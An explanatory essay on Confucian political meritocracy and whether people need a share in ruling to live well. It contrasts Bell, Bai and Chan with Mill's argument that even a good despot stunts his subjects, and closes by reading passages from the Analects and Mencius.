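# Confucian political meritocracy and whether a good life requires a share in ruling

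## Political meritocracy and what counts as ruling

Political meritocracy is a system of government designed to select and promote leaders of above-average ability and virtue. Confucius (551–479 BC) and his early followers gave the idea its classical form in China, teaching that office should go to the able and the good whatever their birth. Since about 2000, a number of philosophers have developed modern versions. Most arguments over these proposals concern whether such leaders would govern well. Even if they would, there is a further question of whether the people under them lose something by having no share in governing.

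The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that people without a share in government lose a great deal. He argued in 1861 that even a good despot, an able and well-meaning absolute ruler, stunts the people he governs. Several modern Confucians deny that anyone needs a share in government to live well. They hold that a person can have a good life as a parent, a teacher, a neighbour or a craftsman while others rule. Their position can be called the flourishing claim, since philosophers use "flourishing" for a life that goes well as a whole.

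The dispute over whether a good life requires a share in ruling divides thinkers differently from the dispute over democracy. The political theorist Joseph Chan doubts that people need politics to grow morally, yet he defends competitive elections. He would add an unelected second chamber to the legislature, a proposal that a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds close to Mill's schemes for giving an educated minority extra weight. Chan and Mill could agree on much of a constitution and still disagree about its effect on the people living under it.

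### Merit in office and merit in jobs

Political meritocracy is a different doctrine from the meritocracy most people now encounter in arguments about university admissions, hiring and pay. Mulligan (2022), in *How East Meets West*, separates the two by what each distributes and why. What he calls "Western" meritocracy gives jobs, income and other scarce goods to the people who deserve them, because justice requires it. "Eastern" meritocracy covers only political offices, and fills them with able people because everyone else will be better off.

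Mulligan imagines a factory with a racist workforce. A black applicant could make ten widgets a day and a white applicant nine, but hostile colleagues would reduce the black applicant's output to eight. Hiring by desert would give the job to the black applicant, who is the better worker, while hiring for results would give it to the white applicant, an awkward implication for a theory of merit. Mulligan expects the Confucian philosopher Tongdong Bai to object that hiring the white applicant violates equal opportunity, and replies that Eastern meritocrats value equal opportunity for its results too.

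For the Confucian, then, authority exists for the good of the governed and is justified by how well it serves them, so office is not a prize that the best people have earned. Chan, in *Confucian Perfectionism*, calls this the service conception of authority, a phrase he borrows from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He adds that the people's willing acceptance is also part of what makes authority legitimate. But in his view neither rulers nor the people have a natural right to rule, so a right to vote needs the same kind of defence as a minister's right to issue orders.

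If a share in power were part of a good life, or the only way to reach one, a government that existed to serve the people would have a strong Confucian reason to give them that share, and the reason would not depend on popular sovereignty. A Confucian who wants to keep power with the able therefore has to address what a good life contains.

Bell (2012), in *Meritocracy Is a Good Thing*, defines political meritocracy as having both leaders with above-average ability and virtue and a selection mechanism designed to choose such leaders. A democracy that happens to elect a gifted president does not qualify, because its selection mechanism was not designed for that purpose. Civil service examinations are not enough either. Mulligan notes that American cities use them widely for middling and junior posts, while voters choose the people at the top. Bell (2026), in *Author's Response*, writes that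 in a political meritocracy there is no sharp line between leaders who make decisions and civil servants who carry them out, and that merit should govern the choice of both.

Daniel Bell, a political theorist at the University of Hong Kong and the best-known advocate of the idea in English, is not quite consistent about how much merit the definition requires. He often writes of "superior" ability and virtue, but when he answers critics of China's present system, he asks only whether it consistently picks officials who are above average, a much lower standard.

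### From the examinations to the revival

Imperial China made the most famous attempt to put political meritocracy into practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) dates the first imperial examinations to the Sui dynasty (581–618). Before then, entry to the bureaucracy depended mainly on family connections. By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), according to Elman's *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (2014), some 1.5 million men sat the county tests every two years, writing essays on the Confucian classics. About 75,000 went on to the provincial examinations and 6,000 to those in the capital. By 1850 the number taking the county tests had tripled. Yet during the entire Ming and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties, only some 50,000 men passed the final palace examination and became high officials.

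Elman is wary of calling the result a meritocracy without qualification. The examiners admitted no women, no Buddhist or Daoist clergy and nobody from the occupations that the state classed as "mean". Peasants, artisans and traders made up nine tenths of the population but hardly appeared among the top graduates, because families first had to pay for years of private study in classical Chinese. The court also deliberately adjusted the results. Candidates from the rich south did so well that in 1425 officials fixed the ratio of southerners to northerners among the highest graduates at 60 to 40. The emperor always had the final say. In Elman's judgement, the merit-based bureaucracy never became independent of the authoritarian system around it.

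Bell writes more warmly of the imperial bureaucracy as a whole, which is older than the examinations, describing it as a machinery for finding superior officials that lasted more than two millennia. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The examinations selected officials with some rigour for a very long time, but they neither chose the emperor nor gave anyone a way to remove him. A modern political meritocracy would also have to select its top leaders by merit, and the imperial record offers little guidance on how to do that.

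The Qing court abolished the examinations in 1905, and the dynasty fell soon afterwards. Over the following decades, the scholars known as New Confucians tried to show that their tradition was compatible with Western liberal democracy. A writer in American Affairs contrasts them with a later movement, "Political Confucianism", whose members look to the classics for an authentically Chinese constitution. Jiang Qing, the best known of them, proposes a three-house legislature, with one house for Confucian scholars.

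Academic philosophy in English took a similar turn. According to Kim's *Introduction* (2016), Confucian political theory began as a mainly democratic project, and scepticism about popular sovereignty and "one person, one vote" came later. Bell, Chan and Bai are the central figures in that later phase, and *The East Asian Challenge for Democracy* (2013), edited by Bell and Li, includes chapters by all three.

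Bell, Bai and Chan disagree about the role of elections. Bell opposes electing a country's top leaders, at least in China. Bai (2020), in *Against Political Equality*, argues for a hybrid of elected and selected bodies, and sums up his idea of legitimacy as "for the people, of the people, but not by the people". Chan thinks elections serve Confucian values better than the non-democratic alternatives, and wants his selected chamber to supplement elections.

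The argument continues. In *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?* (Zhang and Bell 2025), Zhang Qianfan defends electoral democracy against Bell, and both draw on Confucian sources. In April 2026, Bell published another book on ancient Chinese political thought, written as dialogues, which he discussed with China Books Review (2026).

### Four degrees of involvement

"Sharing in rule" can mean several things, and much of the dispute depends on which meaning a writer uses. The most demanding meaning is holding office, as a Ming magistrate did and a cabinet minister does now.

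Below that comes shared control of decisions. *An epistemic case for Confucian democracy* (Ziliotti 2020) calls this democratic participation, through which citizens exercise decision-making power together. The rights to vote and to stand for office make it possible. Voting does not give a citizen an office, but voters can together dismiss officeholders.

Citizens can also influence decisions without controlling them, as when they petition, protest, or speak at a public hearing and somebody else decides. China has experimented a good deal with such consultation. The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren, whom Ziliotti quotes, found these exercises increasingly genuine and often impressive, but party leaders still typically decided which issues came up, how far discussion could go, and at what level of government it took place. Ziliotti uses "political participation" as the wider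 term for any action meant to influence public decisions, with or without a share in control.

The last case is the common life that people share outside government, in families, schools, workplaces and associations. Men who failed the imperial examinations are an example. Elman finds them working as teachers, doctors, printers and managers of lineages, the large kin groups that owned estates in common. They drew up deeds, compiled genealogies and wrote settlements for adoptions and mortgages. They had no office or vote, but some still had a considerable say in how their neighbours lived.

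These degrees are not sharply separated. Private academies, where literati taught, often became centres of political dissent, and some, such as the Donglin Academy in the late Ming, were punished for it. A school or guild can become a channel of influence without anyone planning it.

If ruling means holding office, the claim that a good life does not require ruling is nearly trivial. Elman puts the Ming bureaucracy at some 20,000 officials, in a population that had reached about 200 million by 1600. That is one official for every ten thousand people, and few people would accept a theory on which everyone else could not live well. Classical Athens was an exception because its citizens took turns in office, but no large modern state works that way. Mill could accept the claim in this sense, since most people in a representative government will never govern.

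Chan uses "ruling" more broadly, writing that citizens who elect their leaders are "actively engaging in the act of ruling". On that usage, the claim that a good life requires no share in ruling is bold, because it implies that an entire adult population could go without the vote or any chance of office and miss nothing a good life needs. Mill denied this, and so do many Confucian democrats, who defend popular control on Confucian grounds.

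A still bolder version would also remove people's political influence, leaving them only family, work and associations. Confucian meritocrats, who would give leaders selected for merit at least as much power as elected ones, seldom go so far. According to Ziliotti, they usually reply to critics that wise leaders would consult widely and encourage public discussion. Bai would also let everyone take full part in local affairs, so the contested part of his view concerns national government.

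### Three claims about participation

People who say that participation matters to a good life may mean that it is part of such a life, as friendship is. They may instead mean that it is a necessary means to one, as food is, or only one helpful means among several, as travel is for some people and reading is for others.

The three views differ about an imaginary country whose citizens have no control over their government but have become, through their work and associations, as thoughtful, enterprising and public-spirited as any people on earth. Someone who thinks political participation is part of the good life will say that these citizens still lack something. Someone who thinks it is a necessary means of developing such qualities will say that no such country could exist. Someone who thinks it is merely helpful can accept both that the country could exist and that its citizens can live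 fully good lives.

The three claims therefore need different evidence. One convincing example of a country whose people live well without a share in power would refute the claim that such a share is necessary. The example would have to be a country, because Mill's worry was about a whole people. A contented citizen of a democracy who never votes proves little, because other people's votes still restrain the government. No survey could refute the claim that participation is part of a good life, because that claim rests on a judgement about value.

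Confucian democrats have mostly argued that democratic participation is necessary. In Ziliotti's summary of their case, citizens need it to have the opportunity to cultivate virtues such as benevolence and righteousness. Chan, whom she quotes, replies that people can take part in many social settings, and he finds it unclear whether moral growth requires taking part in politics. His reply challenges the claim of necessity, but voting may still do many people some good. If political participation helps large numbers of people who have few other opportunities for the same kind of growth, a government that exists to serve them has a reason to provide it.

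One can also defend the vote without any claim about flourishing. Ziliotti defends democracy on the ground that elections force leaders to attend to what ordinary people know, and so lead to better decisions. Kim, himself a Confucian democrat, values democracy for its own sake in societies whose members disagree deeply about how to live. Both arguments could hold even if the flourishing claim is true.

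### The good life in Confucian terms

The account of a good life used here comes largely from Chan. He concedes that the classical texts have no equivalent term, and offers his account as a fair reconstruction. He suggests that early Confucians thought the good life for a normal human being consisted of material well-being, moral self-cultivation and virtuous social relationships, with sagehood as the highest good. Moral self-cultivation is the lifelong work of improving one's character by developing virtues such as benevolence, righteousness, public-spiritedness and a readiness to defer to authority.

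The parts of the good life depend on one another. Ziliotti explains that early Confucians thought people needed sufficient material welfare to grow morally, so a government had to feed people before it could hope to improve them, though improving them was the higher aim. On this view, relationships are part of the good life in their own right, and having a good character is also largely a matter of being, for example, a good daughter or a loyal friend.

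The flourishing claim is initially plausible because political power does not appear on Chan's list. But power could still be part of something that does. If people learn public spirit only by handling public business, self-cultivation requires some participation in politics. If fellow citizens stand in an ethical relationship, as parents and children do, deciding things together might be one way to conduct that relationship well.

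The other two philosophers give slightly different lists. In earlier work that Ziliotti quotes, Bai includes "moral and political" needs among those that a government should enable average citizens to meet, but this is much less than promising them control. Bell thinks the good life consists partly, perhaps mainly, of humane social relations that begin in the family and extend outwards, and he adds from Marx the realization of one's creative talents. He admits that these two ideals are in tension.

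Sagehood makes it harder to say whether a good life requires a share in ruling. Chan's summary sets one standard for a normal human being and a higher one for the best life, and the tradition's great models of the best life were sage-kings, who ruled. A farmer or a schoolteacher may well meet the ordinary standard without any share in power. Whether they could also meet the higher one depends on whether ruling was part of the sage-kings' excellence or only a way their circumstances allowed them to use it.

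## Mill's argument that a good despot stunts the people he governs

John Stuart Mill had firsthand experience of government by outside experts, having worked for many years as an official of the East India Company, which ruled much of India without Indians' consent. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he attacks what he calls a common saying, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. Mill thinks nobody can be sure, and estimates that for every despot who now and then reforms an abuse, ninety-nine do nothing but create them. But he wants an argument that would hold even if a good despot were guaranteed.

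Mill argues that people with no part in government become weaker in intellect, initiative and public concern, however well others rule them. This stunting thesis treats participation mostly as a necessary means to a good life, not as part of one. Mill values an active, energetic character for its own sake, calling it "intrinsically the best", and he wants people to share in government because he thinks most of them cannot acquire such a character otherwise. Facts about how people develop under different governments are therefore directly relevant to his case.

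### Two tests of a government

Mill thinks good government depends above all on the people who live under it. Rules of procedure achieve little where witnesses lie and judges take bribes, and a wide franchise achieves little where voters choose whoever spends most on the election. So Mill judges a government "by what it makes of the citizens, and what it does with them". He asks how well its institutions use people's existing good qualities and how far they improve them. He sorts these qualities into moral, intellectual and active.

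Mill's example is a court. The justice it delivers depends on the worth of the judges and of the public that watches them, and on the arrangements that put this worth to use, such as the method of choosing judges, open hearings and the rules of evidence. The arrangements can do nothing alone, and Mill compares political checks to a bridle, which cannot steer a horse without a rider.

The two tests overlap, because good laws and fair courts also improve the people who live under them. But Mill thinks the form of government matters much less to administration than to the training of the people. The best tax system or law of evidence for a free country would generally be the best for an absolute monarchy too, though the monarch is less likely to adopt it. Mill can therefore accept that a good despot might run the country very well and still condemn his rule for its effect on his subjects.

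Mill thinks popular government is better than despotism both at managing public affairs and at improving people's character. His argument about public affairs is that rulers tend to overlook the interests of people who have no share in power. The Parliament of his day contained no working men. He accepted that its members sincerely wished the working classes well, but he doubted that any of them ever looked at a question through a working man's eyes. Nearly all the leading members thought employers were plainly right about strikes, and Mill thought this was because they had never heard the other side properly argued. This is a good reason to give people the vote, even if exclusion from politics harms no one's character.

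Mill gives more weight to improvement than to the other test, partly because the people's qualities drive the machinery of government. He had ended *On Liberty* (1859) with the same thought, writing that a state that dwarfs its citizens to make them more docile will find that "with small men no great thing can really be accomplished". A Confucian could accept both tests, since the early Confucians also ranked improving the people above feeding them. The disagreement is over whether people need a share in power to improve.

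### The good despot, step by step

Mill starts by granting that the despot makes good laws and reforms bad ones, puts the best men in positions of trust, and taxes as lightly and does justice as well as the state of the country allows. He points out that this is a large concession. The ruler would have to be "all-seeing" as well as good, with correct and detailed knowledge of every branch of administration in every district, and he would have only the same twenty-four hours a day as a labourer. Failing that, he would need to pick out many honest and able officials, and also the very few whom he could trust to supervise the rest. Mill doubts that anyone fit for the job would accept it, except to escape some intolerable evil and prepare the way for something better.

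Mill then sets this difficulty aside as well. He imagines one man of "superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of "a mentally passive people". "Superhuman" refers to the ruler's capacity for attention and work. Mill has already granted him virtue and intelligence, so he has every quality a subject could want in a ruler. Mill thinks the people's passivity follows from the very idea of absolute power, because someone else makes every decision about their common interests.

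Mill thinks despotism weakens people's minds by removing their motive to use them. Few people will bother to think when their thoughts can have no effect, or prepare for work they will never be allowed to do. A despot's subjects may speculate about pure theory. They may also make practical suggestions, but only those who already have a reputation can hope that anyone in power will listen. People will still need some intelligence to run a household or a trade, "within a certain narrow range of ideas", and the country will have scientists, trained bureaucrats and often a great deal of talent organised for war. But the general public will know public affairs only in the way that people who have never handled a tool know a craft.

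Moral feeling suffers in the same way. "The food of feeling is action," Mill writes, and he thinks even love within a family depends on the things people choose to do for one another. "Let a person have nothing to do for his country," he goes on, "and he will not care for it." He doubts that religion can keep people's minds on something larger than themselves, because under a despot it shrinks to a private concern with one's own salvation, which a thoroughly selfish person can share. People then give themselves up to their material interests and, once those are met, to amusement. Mill thinks this begins a national decline that often ends in conquest.

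Mill argues that in a civilised country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because he saps people's energies more. In his view, Augustus's mild rule left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. Mill adds that a bad despot may leave his people alone once he has satisfied his own appetites, while a good one insists on making them do their own business better than they know how. His example is Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, who bound the leading French manufacturers to fixed processes for their own good.

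Mill allows that giving his subjects a real education would be a good despot's best excuse for his rule. But he argues that any education that makes people more than machines will eventually lead them to claim control of their own actions. His example is the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who had Jesuit teachers.

The despot might instead allow a free press, leave local affairs to local people and even consult an elected council, while keeping the power to tax and the final word on laws and their execution. Mill admits that such a ruler would do away with "a considerable part of the evils characteristic of despotism", because political ability and an independent public opinion could grow. But sooner or later the majority will oppose him on something. If he gives way, he becomes a constitutional king, differing from others only in that nobody can remove him. If he silences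 his opponents, he is a despot again and the old evils return. If he allows the opposition to continue and ignores it, the result is a lasting quarrel between a nation and one man, which Mill thinks the man must lose. As long as the arrangement lasts, the citizens know that they hold their freedom by his permission.

This passage matters more to the dispute with Confucians than the picture of the silent nation, because hardly any modern Confucian defends a ruler who consults nobody. Bai would open local affairs to everyone, and meritocrats generally expect wise leaders to encourage public discussion. Mill largely stops arguing that a government of this kind stunts people and instead predicts that it will not last. That prediction is less certain than he suggests, since a government can give way on some questions and stand firm on others for a long time, and a majority that opposes it one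 year may support it the next. The stunting argument then rests on the harm of knowing that one's liberties depend on somebody's goodwill, and Mill does not show how great that harm is.

### Active and passive characters

Mill's argument relies on a contrast between two types of character. The active person struggles against evils and tries to make circumstances serve his purposes, while the passive person endures evils and adapts to circumstances. Mill thinks the active type is better, because all intellectual superiority comes from active effort and improvement in human affairs is the work of people who were not content. He says that moralists tend to prefer the passive type, as do most people, because a submissive neighbour is no threat.

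Mill sees more room for doubt about moral goodness, since a passive person might at least be harmless. But he argues that most apparent contentment is discontent combined with laziness. People who want what others have but make no effort to get it come to resent those who succeed. The contentment he admires is the ability to do cheerfully without what one cannot have, which people learn by testing their strength against difficulties.

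This claim is at least plausible as psychology, but Mill's evidence for it is bad. He ranks whole peoples by envy, with "the Orientals" first and some southern Europeans next, citing the envious man in Eastern tales and the superstition of the evil eye. He also reports that when something goes wrong, the French say one must have patience and the English say "What a shame!" Even if these differences were real, none of this shows that forms of government produced them.

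His better evidence concerns what public duties do to the people who carry them out. Mill says that most men's work is a routine done to satisfy daily wants, and that it never leads their minds beyond themselves and their families, as public business does. The ordinary Athenian sat in the popular courts and voted in the assembly, and Mill thinks this raised his intellectual standard far above that of any other mass of people, ancient or modern. As proof he cites the quality of the speeches that orators thought worth giving to such an audience. Englishmen of the lower middle class get a smaller benefit of the same kind from serving on juries and in parish offices. Mill thinks this must give them a very different range of ideas from men who have only ever copied documents or stood behind a counter.

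Mill puts even more value on the moral instruction that citizens get from public duties. A juror or parish officer has to weigh interests that are not his own and decide by a rule other than his private preferences, usually beside people who are more used to doing so. Where nobody has such duties, Mill says, a neighbour is only ever a rival, and a lawgiver could hope at most for a flock of sheep "innocently nibbling the grass side by side".

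Little of this concerns voting for a national government. Mill observes that citizens can read newspapers, attend meetings and send petitions between parliamentary elections, but that this gives them practice "more in thinking than in action". He calls local institutions the chief instrument of the citizens' public education, because many people take a turn in local office, including people lower down the social scale. A meritocrat could set up juries and elected parish councils under an unelected national government.

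Mill would answer that partial inclusion brings only part of the benefit. People whom the constitution leaves out must "plead from outside the door", which discourages them, and he thinks freedom has its full effect only on someone who is, or expects to become, as fully privileged a citizen as any other. He may be right about the discouragement, but he offers no case in which local participation alone failed to educate people. His jury example also has a weakness, since the men who served may have had wider interests than the clerks and shopmen before they took up any public duty.

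### The argument as numbered premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A government is good so far as it manages public affairs well and improves the intellectual, moral and active qualities of the people, and the improvement matters more.
2. A despot, however able and well-meaning, gives his subjects no part in deciding or conducting their common affairs.
3. Most people develop a faculty only by using it, and use it only when they expect some practical result.
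4. Exclusion from politics weakens people's faculties in general, because work and family life give most people too little else to use them on. **(Confucians who hold the flourishing claim deny this premise.)**
5. A good despot's subjects therefore become weaker in intellect, initiative and public concern.
6. A despot who tries to prevent this by education or free discussion creates a public that will demand control, and he must then give in to it or suppress it.
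7. For any people capable of governing itself, a good despotism is therefore worse than a government in which the people share.

Without premise 4, the other premises would show only that people who never take part in politics are bad at it. Someone who never plays the violin plays it badly but may do everything else well. Mill also needs the claim that nothing in ordinary life can substitute for public business. Chan, who thinks that taking part in common life is enough, rejects this claim.

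Mill himself supplies some of the best evidence against premise 4. In his *Principles of Political Economy*, he discusses peasants who own their land or hold it securely at a fixed rent, in passages collected in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (Chiu and Taylor 2011). Mill thought the mind develops most where people use it most, and that nothing exercises it like looking after many interests at once. He credited this kind of farming with making people industrious, intelligent, frugal and prudent, and called it "an instrument of popular education". Peasants can gain all of this without a vote. His worry about such farmers was that they might become too careful about money.

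Mill's view of the peasants suggests that the stunting thesis combines several claims of unequal strength. The claim about public concern is the most plausible, since even a demanding farm gives its owner little reason to think about strangers. The claims about intellect and initiative are much weaker, because a demanding trade can develop both. Even the claim about public concern needs some care, because Mill requires only that a person have something to do for his country. A soldier, a village teacher or a volunteer in a flood has that without any control over the government.

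### How meritocratic Mill was himself

Mill objected to despotism but was willing to give skilled people a great deal of power. He called all of government "skilled employment". He wanted no executive officials chosen by popular vote, and he thought the election of judges, which some American states had introduced, was one of the most dangerous errors democracy had yet made. He thought ministers should answer for the officials they appoint, and civil service recruits should win their places in competitive examinations. He insisted on competition because a pass mark, in the long run, keeps out only "absolute dunces". Examiners usually pass a weak candidate rather than ruin his prospects to do a duty that nobody will notice.

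Mill would also have taken the drafting of laws away from Parliament. Under his scheme, a commission no larger than a cabinet drafts every bill. The Crown appoints its members for five years, and the two Houses can remove them for misconduct or for refusing to draft what Parliament has asked for. Parliament may pass a bill, reject it or send it back, but may not alter it. Mill thought a large assembly was unfit to govern or draft laws, but well suited to watching those who do, hearing grievances and turning out a bad government.

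The best-known of these proposals is plural voting. Mill argues that everyone should have a voice, but not necessarily an equal one. When two people share an interest and disagree, the judgement of the wiser or better one is worth more, and a constitution that counts the two as equal "assert[s] a thing which is not". Since nobody can rank individuals by wisdom, Mill proposes rough indicators. An employer, a foreman or a banker who had done the job for perhaps three years might have two or more votes, and so might members of the professions and university graduates. He rejects wealth as a test in principle, because it depends much more on accident than on merit. He also insists that anyone, however poor, must be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination, and that the educated must never have enough votes to outvote everyone else combined.

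Mill did not regard extra votes for the educated as a temporary precaution. He thought equal voting wrong in principle because it teaches citizens that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. But he limited the extra votes out of the same concern for character that underlies his case against the despot. He thought that people whom nobody can resist stop listening to reasons, whether they are a ruling few or a ruling many. In his view, minds develop best when people have enough power to make reason prevail but not enough to override it.

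Plural voting fits awkwardly with what Mill says about juries. If freedom has its full effect only on citizens as fully privileged as any other, a labourer with one vote beside a banker with three has lost some of that effect. Mill can reply that the open examination lets the labourer look forward to earning more votes himself. He also thinks that having a smaller say is different in kind from having none. Everyone has a right to feel insulted at "being made a nobody", he says, but only a fool resents that some opinions deserve more weight than his own. Many people since have resented it, and if a lesser vote discourages them, it harms them on Mill's own account of character.

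Scholars disagree about whether Mill's case for political participation is consistent with his support for expert government. Halliday, in *Government, Bureaucracy, Voting*, finds a paradox in a theory that makes political participation essential to a people's education while distrusting the competence of their ordinary representatives. Van Waarden (2015), in *John Stuart Mill on Civil Service Recruitment*, argues that Mill saw expert bureaucracy and democracy as compatible. Mill's text supports van Waarden, at least on constitutional arrangements. In the chapter *Of the Infirmities and Dangers to Which Representative Government Is Liable*, Mill concedes that a bureaucracy accumulates experience and practical knowledge that a popular government lacks. But he says that bureaucracies die of routine, and China's mandarins seem to him an example. He would leave the skilled work to trained officials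 and give the power to choose, watch and control them to the people for whose benefit they work.

Here Mill disagrees with Bell, who wants leaders as well as civil servants chosen on merit. Mill wanted about as much merit among officials as Bell does, but he would not let them choose the leaders they answer to.

### The exception for peoples he thought unready

Mill did not apply the argument to everyone. *On Liberty* allows despotism over "barbarians" if it aims at their improvement and achieves it. In *Considerations*, Mill argues that a people living in "savage independence" must first learn to obey, and that only a nearly despotic government can teach them. People who have been slaves, he says, can already obey a direct order but must learn to follow general rules. They need what he calls "the government of leading-strings", after the straps parents used to hold up a child learning to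 walk. Such a government keeps force in reserve but seldom uses it, and leaves people to do much for themselves. Mill's examples are the Incas and the Jesuits of Paraguay. He accepts leading-strings only as a way of teaching a people to walk alone.

Chiu and Taylor read these passages as a theory of a despot who prepares the end of his own rule. In their reconstruction, the ruler first secures obedience and steady work. He then replaces arbitrary commands with law and gives people enough control over their own labour to develop prudence and self-control. Chiu and Taylor think peasant ownership is a better model for this than Mill's example of Paraguay. Next, the ruler encourages his subjects to resist local tyrants and draws them into a wider national life. Finally, he calls their representatives to advise him. By then the country has both the institutions of self-government and a people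 able to run them, so his rule is no longer justified.

Mill's most promising explanation of why a despot would prepare his people for self-government is that rulers do it without meaning to. The French kings built up their power by protecting serfs and towns against feudal lords, and so weakened the habit of submission among the people they protected. Where no local ruler is suitable, Mill turns to foreign rulers from a more advanced country. He prefers a specialised body such as the East India Company to direct rule by Parliament, because he thinks such a body has no duty except to the people it governs. His own account of India is discouraging. British officials in Bengal mistook the zemindars, a hereditary class of rent collectors, for landowners and gave them the land. Mill wrote that the officials hoped to create landlords who would improve the land, as English ones did, but instead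 created landlords like those in Ireland, who did not.

Critics reject the exception. According to Chiu and Taylor, Uday Singh Mehta objects that Mill puts progress above consent and so overlooks the exploitation that empire involved, and Jennifer Pitts objects that he avoids asking whether colonial rule is inherently prone to abuse. Chiu and Taylor think both critics neglect Mill's theory of development, but also find that theory faulty. Mill never explains why foreign officials would care more about their subjects' interests than local rulers would. In *The Subjection of Women* he treats it as a commonplace that men are unfit for power even over their wives, for whom they usually have some affection, yet he trusts administrators with power over strangers.

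Critics also note that Mill wants officials of superior virtue and intelligence but selects them by examination, as though a test of intelligence would also identify virtue. Any meritocracy that relies on examinations faces the same objection. Mill's exception for peoples not yet ready for self-government also leaves that judgment to the ruler, who has a strong incentive to find that his subjects are not ready.

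The exception is also a problem for the stunting thesis. If a despot can make people more prudent, more intelligent and more willing to resist oppression, then exclusion from power does not always weaken them. Mill has to say that despotism improves a people up to a certain point and stunts them after it. One of his two main examples is China, where he says "paternal despotism" suited the country well until it reached a certain level of civilisation, then brought it to a permanent halt "for want of mental liberty and individuality". Mill knew little about China, and he qualifies his discussion of the mandarins with "as far as known to us". The failed examination candidates whom Elman found teaching and managing estates do not seem to have stagnated, though the state did punish some dissenting academies.

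Mill excused despotism only when it was temporary. He accepted a temporary dictatorship even in a free nation, provided that the dictator, like Solon in Athens, used all his power to remove whatever kept the people from governing themselves. Bai does not present his mixture of elected and selected bodies as a transitional stage, so he cannot use Mill's justification. He has to show that people can live well under such a government permanently.

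## What the Confucian classics say about governing and the good life

Three classical texts supply most of the evidence on whether ruling was part of the sage-kings' excellence or only one use of it. The *Analects* collects sayings of Confucius and his disciples, and the *Mencius* records the teaching of Mencius, a follower who lived in the fourth century BC. The *Great Learning* is a short treatise that was later grouped with the other two in the Four Books, the core of the civil service examination syllabus. None of the three discusses voting by ordinary people, which their writers had never seen, so they bear on shared control only indirectly.

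Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, a translation for students, describes the Analects as an anthology that grew over two or three centuries and doubts that much of it preserves Confucius's own words. Confucius and Mencius also both wanted office and mostly failed to get it. Confucius spent about fifteen years travelling from state to state, looking for a ruler who would employ him. Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, writes that Mencius became a high adviser to the king of Qi around 314 BC, then resigned when he concluded that the king wanted to use his name to justify a war of conquest. Their praise of life out of office may therefore be partly consolation, though it could still be right.

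### Living well without office

In *Analects* 2.21, someone asks Confucius why he does not engage in government. He replies with a line from an older classic, the *Documents*, about being filial to one's parents and a friend to one's brothers. To apply this, he says, "is also to engage in government", and he asks why anyone should need to make a special effort to govern. He extends the word "government" to family life, so that a good son already takes part in it. This seems to tell people without office that they are missing nothing, though Confucius does not say that a person can do without a part in government. Someone who thinks people need a share in power could accept the wider usage and still ask whether the family gives them enough of one.

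A later exchange, 13.20, also counts against a simple reading of 2.21. A disciple asks what makes a man deserve to be called a gentleman. Confucius ranks first the man who has a sense of shame and can go abroad as an envoy without disgracing his lord, and second the man whose clan calls him filial. Public service therefore ranks above family virtue, at least for the educated men Confucius taught. Yet when the disciple asks about those who actually hold power, Confucius dismisses them as men "you measure by bucket or scoop", which suggests that he thinks a good son is a better man than a bad minister.

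People most often quote Analects 11.26 in support of the private life. Confucius asks four disciples what they would do if someone recognised their talents and gave them a position. Zilu would govern a state of a thousand chariots, beset by famine and invading armies, and make its people courageous within three years. Ran You would make a small territory prosperous. Gongxi Hua would like to be a minor officer at ceremonies. Zeng Xi, who has been playing the zither, says that in late spring he would go out with some young men and boys, bathe in the River Yi, stand in the wind on the rain-dance stage and come home chanting. Confucius sighs and says, "I am with Dian" (Zeng Xi's personal name).

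Confucius clearly seems to prefer the spring outing to the three careers. What this implies about government is less clear. Zeng Xi may be describing a ceremony, since the rain-dance stage was a ritual site, or the life people lead once somebody has governed well. Confucius smiles at Zilu, but he later explains that he did so because running a state requires ritual propriety and Zilu spoke without deference. He does not criticise Zilu for wanting to run one. Eno thinks that the whole passage is a late elaboration of two shorter ones, and that somebody added the explanation of the smile later still. The passage may therefore reflect what Confucius's school came to admire more than his own views.

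Mencius is more explicit in 7A20, where he says that the junzi, the Confucian exemplary person, takes joy in three things, and that "ruling as king of the world is not among them". The first joy is that his parents are alive and his brothers free from trouble. The second is that he has nothing to be ashamed of before Heaven or other people, and the third is teaching the most talented of the young. Mencius then repeats the remark about ruling. A farmer could have the first two joys, though the third requires some learning and good pupils.

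This passage is the best classical evidence for the claim that people can flourish without a share in ruling, but it shows only that a person can live well without being king of the world. Almost everybody, Mill included, agrees with that. Mencius was correcting ambitious men who thought supreme power was the greatest thing they could have. He wasn't considering whether a whole people loses something when it has no say in government.

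### The pull of public service

In 7A21, the passage right after the three joys, Mencius says that the junzi takes joy in standing at the centre of the world and bringing peace to everyone in it. This is compatible with the three joys if the junzi cares nothing for the position of king but a great deal for what a king could do. Mencius adds that the nature of the junzi does not lie in this joy. His nature consists of humanity, righteousness, ritual and wisdom, and success in the world does not increase it, nor does failure diminish it. So a good person without power misses a chance to do good and a source of joy, but is no worse as a person.

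Mencius gives the same advice to a travelling counsellor in 7A9, saying that a gentleman should be untroubled whether or not rulers employ him. The good men of old bettered everyone in the world when they held office, and when rulers would not employ them, "they bettered themselves alone" and set an example others could see.

Mencius sounds more troubled about being out of office in 3B3, where he reports that Confucius grew anxious after three months without a ruler to serve, and that people in earlier times offered condolences to a man in that position. He compares a gentleman's service in office to a farmer's ploughing. The concern was partly practical, since a gentleman without an income from office could not afford the sacrifices to his ancestors. But the comparison also makes government the proper work of one class, so losing office harms a gentleman in a way that never having held it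 does not harm a farmer.

The *Great Learning* connects personal and political improvement more tightly. According to the Indiana University translation in the Matheson Trust's *The Great Learning*, those in ancient times who wished to make bright virtue brilliant throughout the world first ordered their states. To do that they first aligned their households, and to align their households they first cultivated themselves. Cultivating themselves depended in turn on the mind, the intentions and the understanding. The text then reverses the sequence, from understanding to a world at peace.

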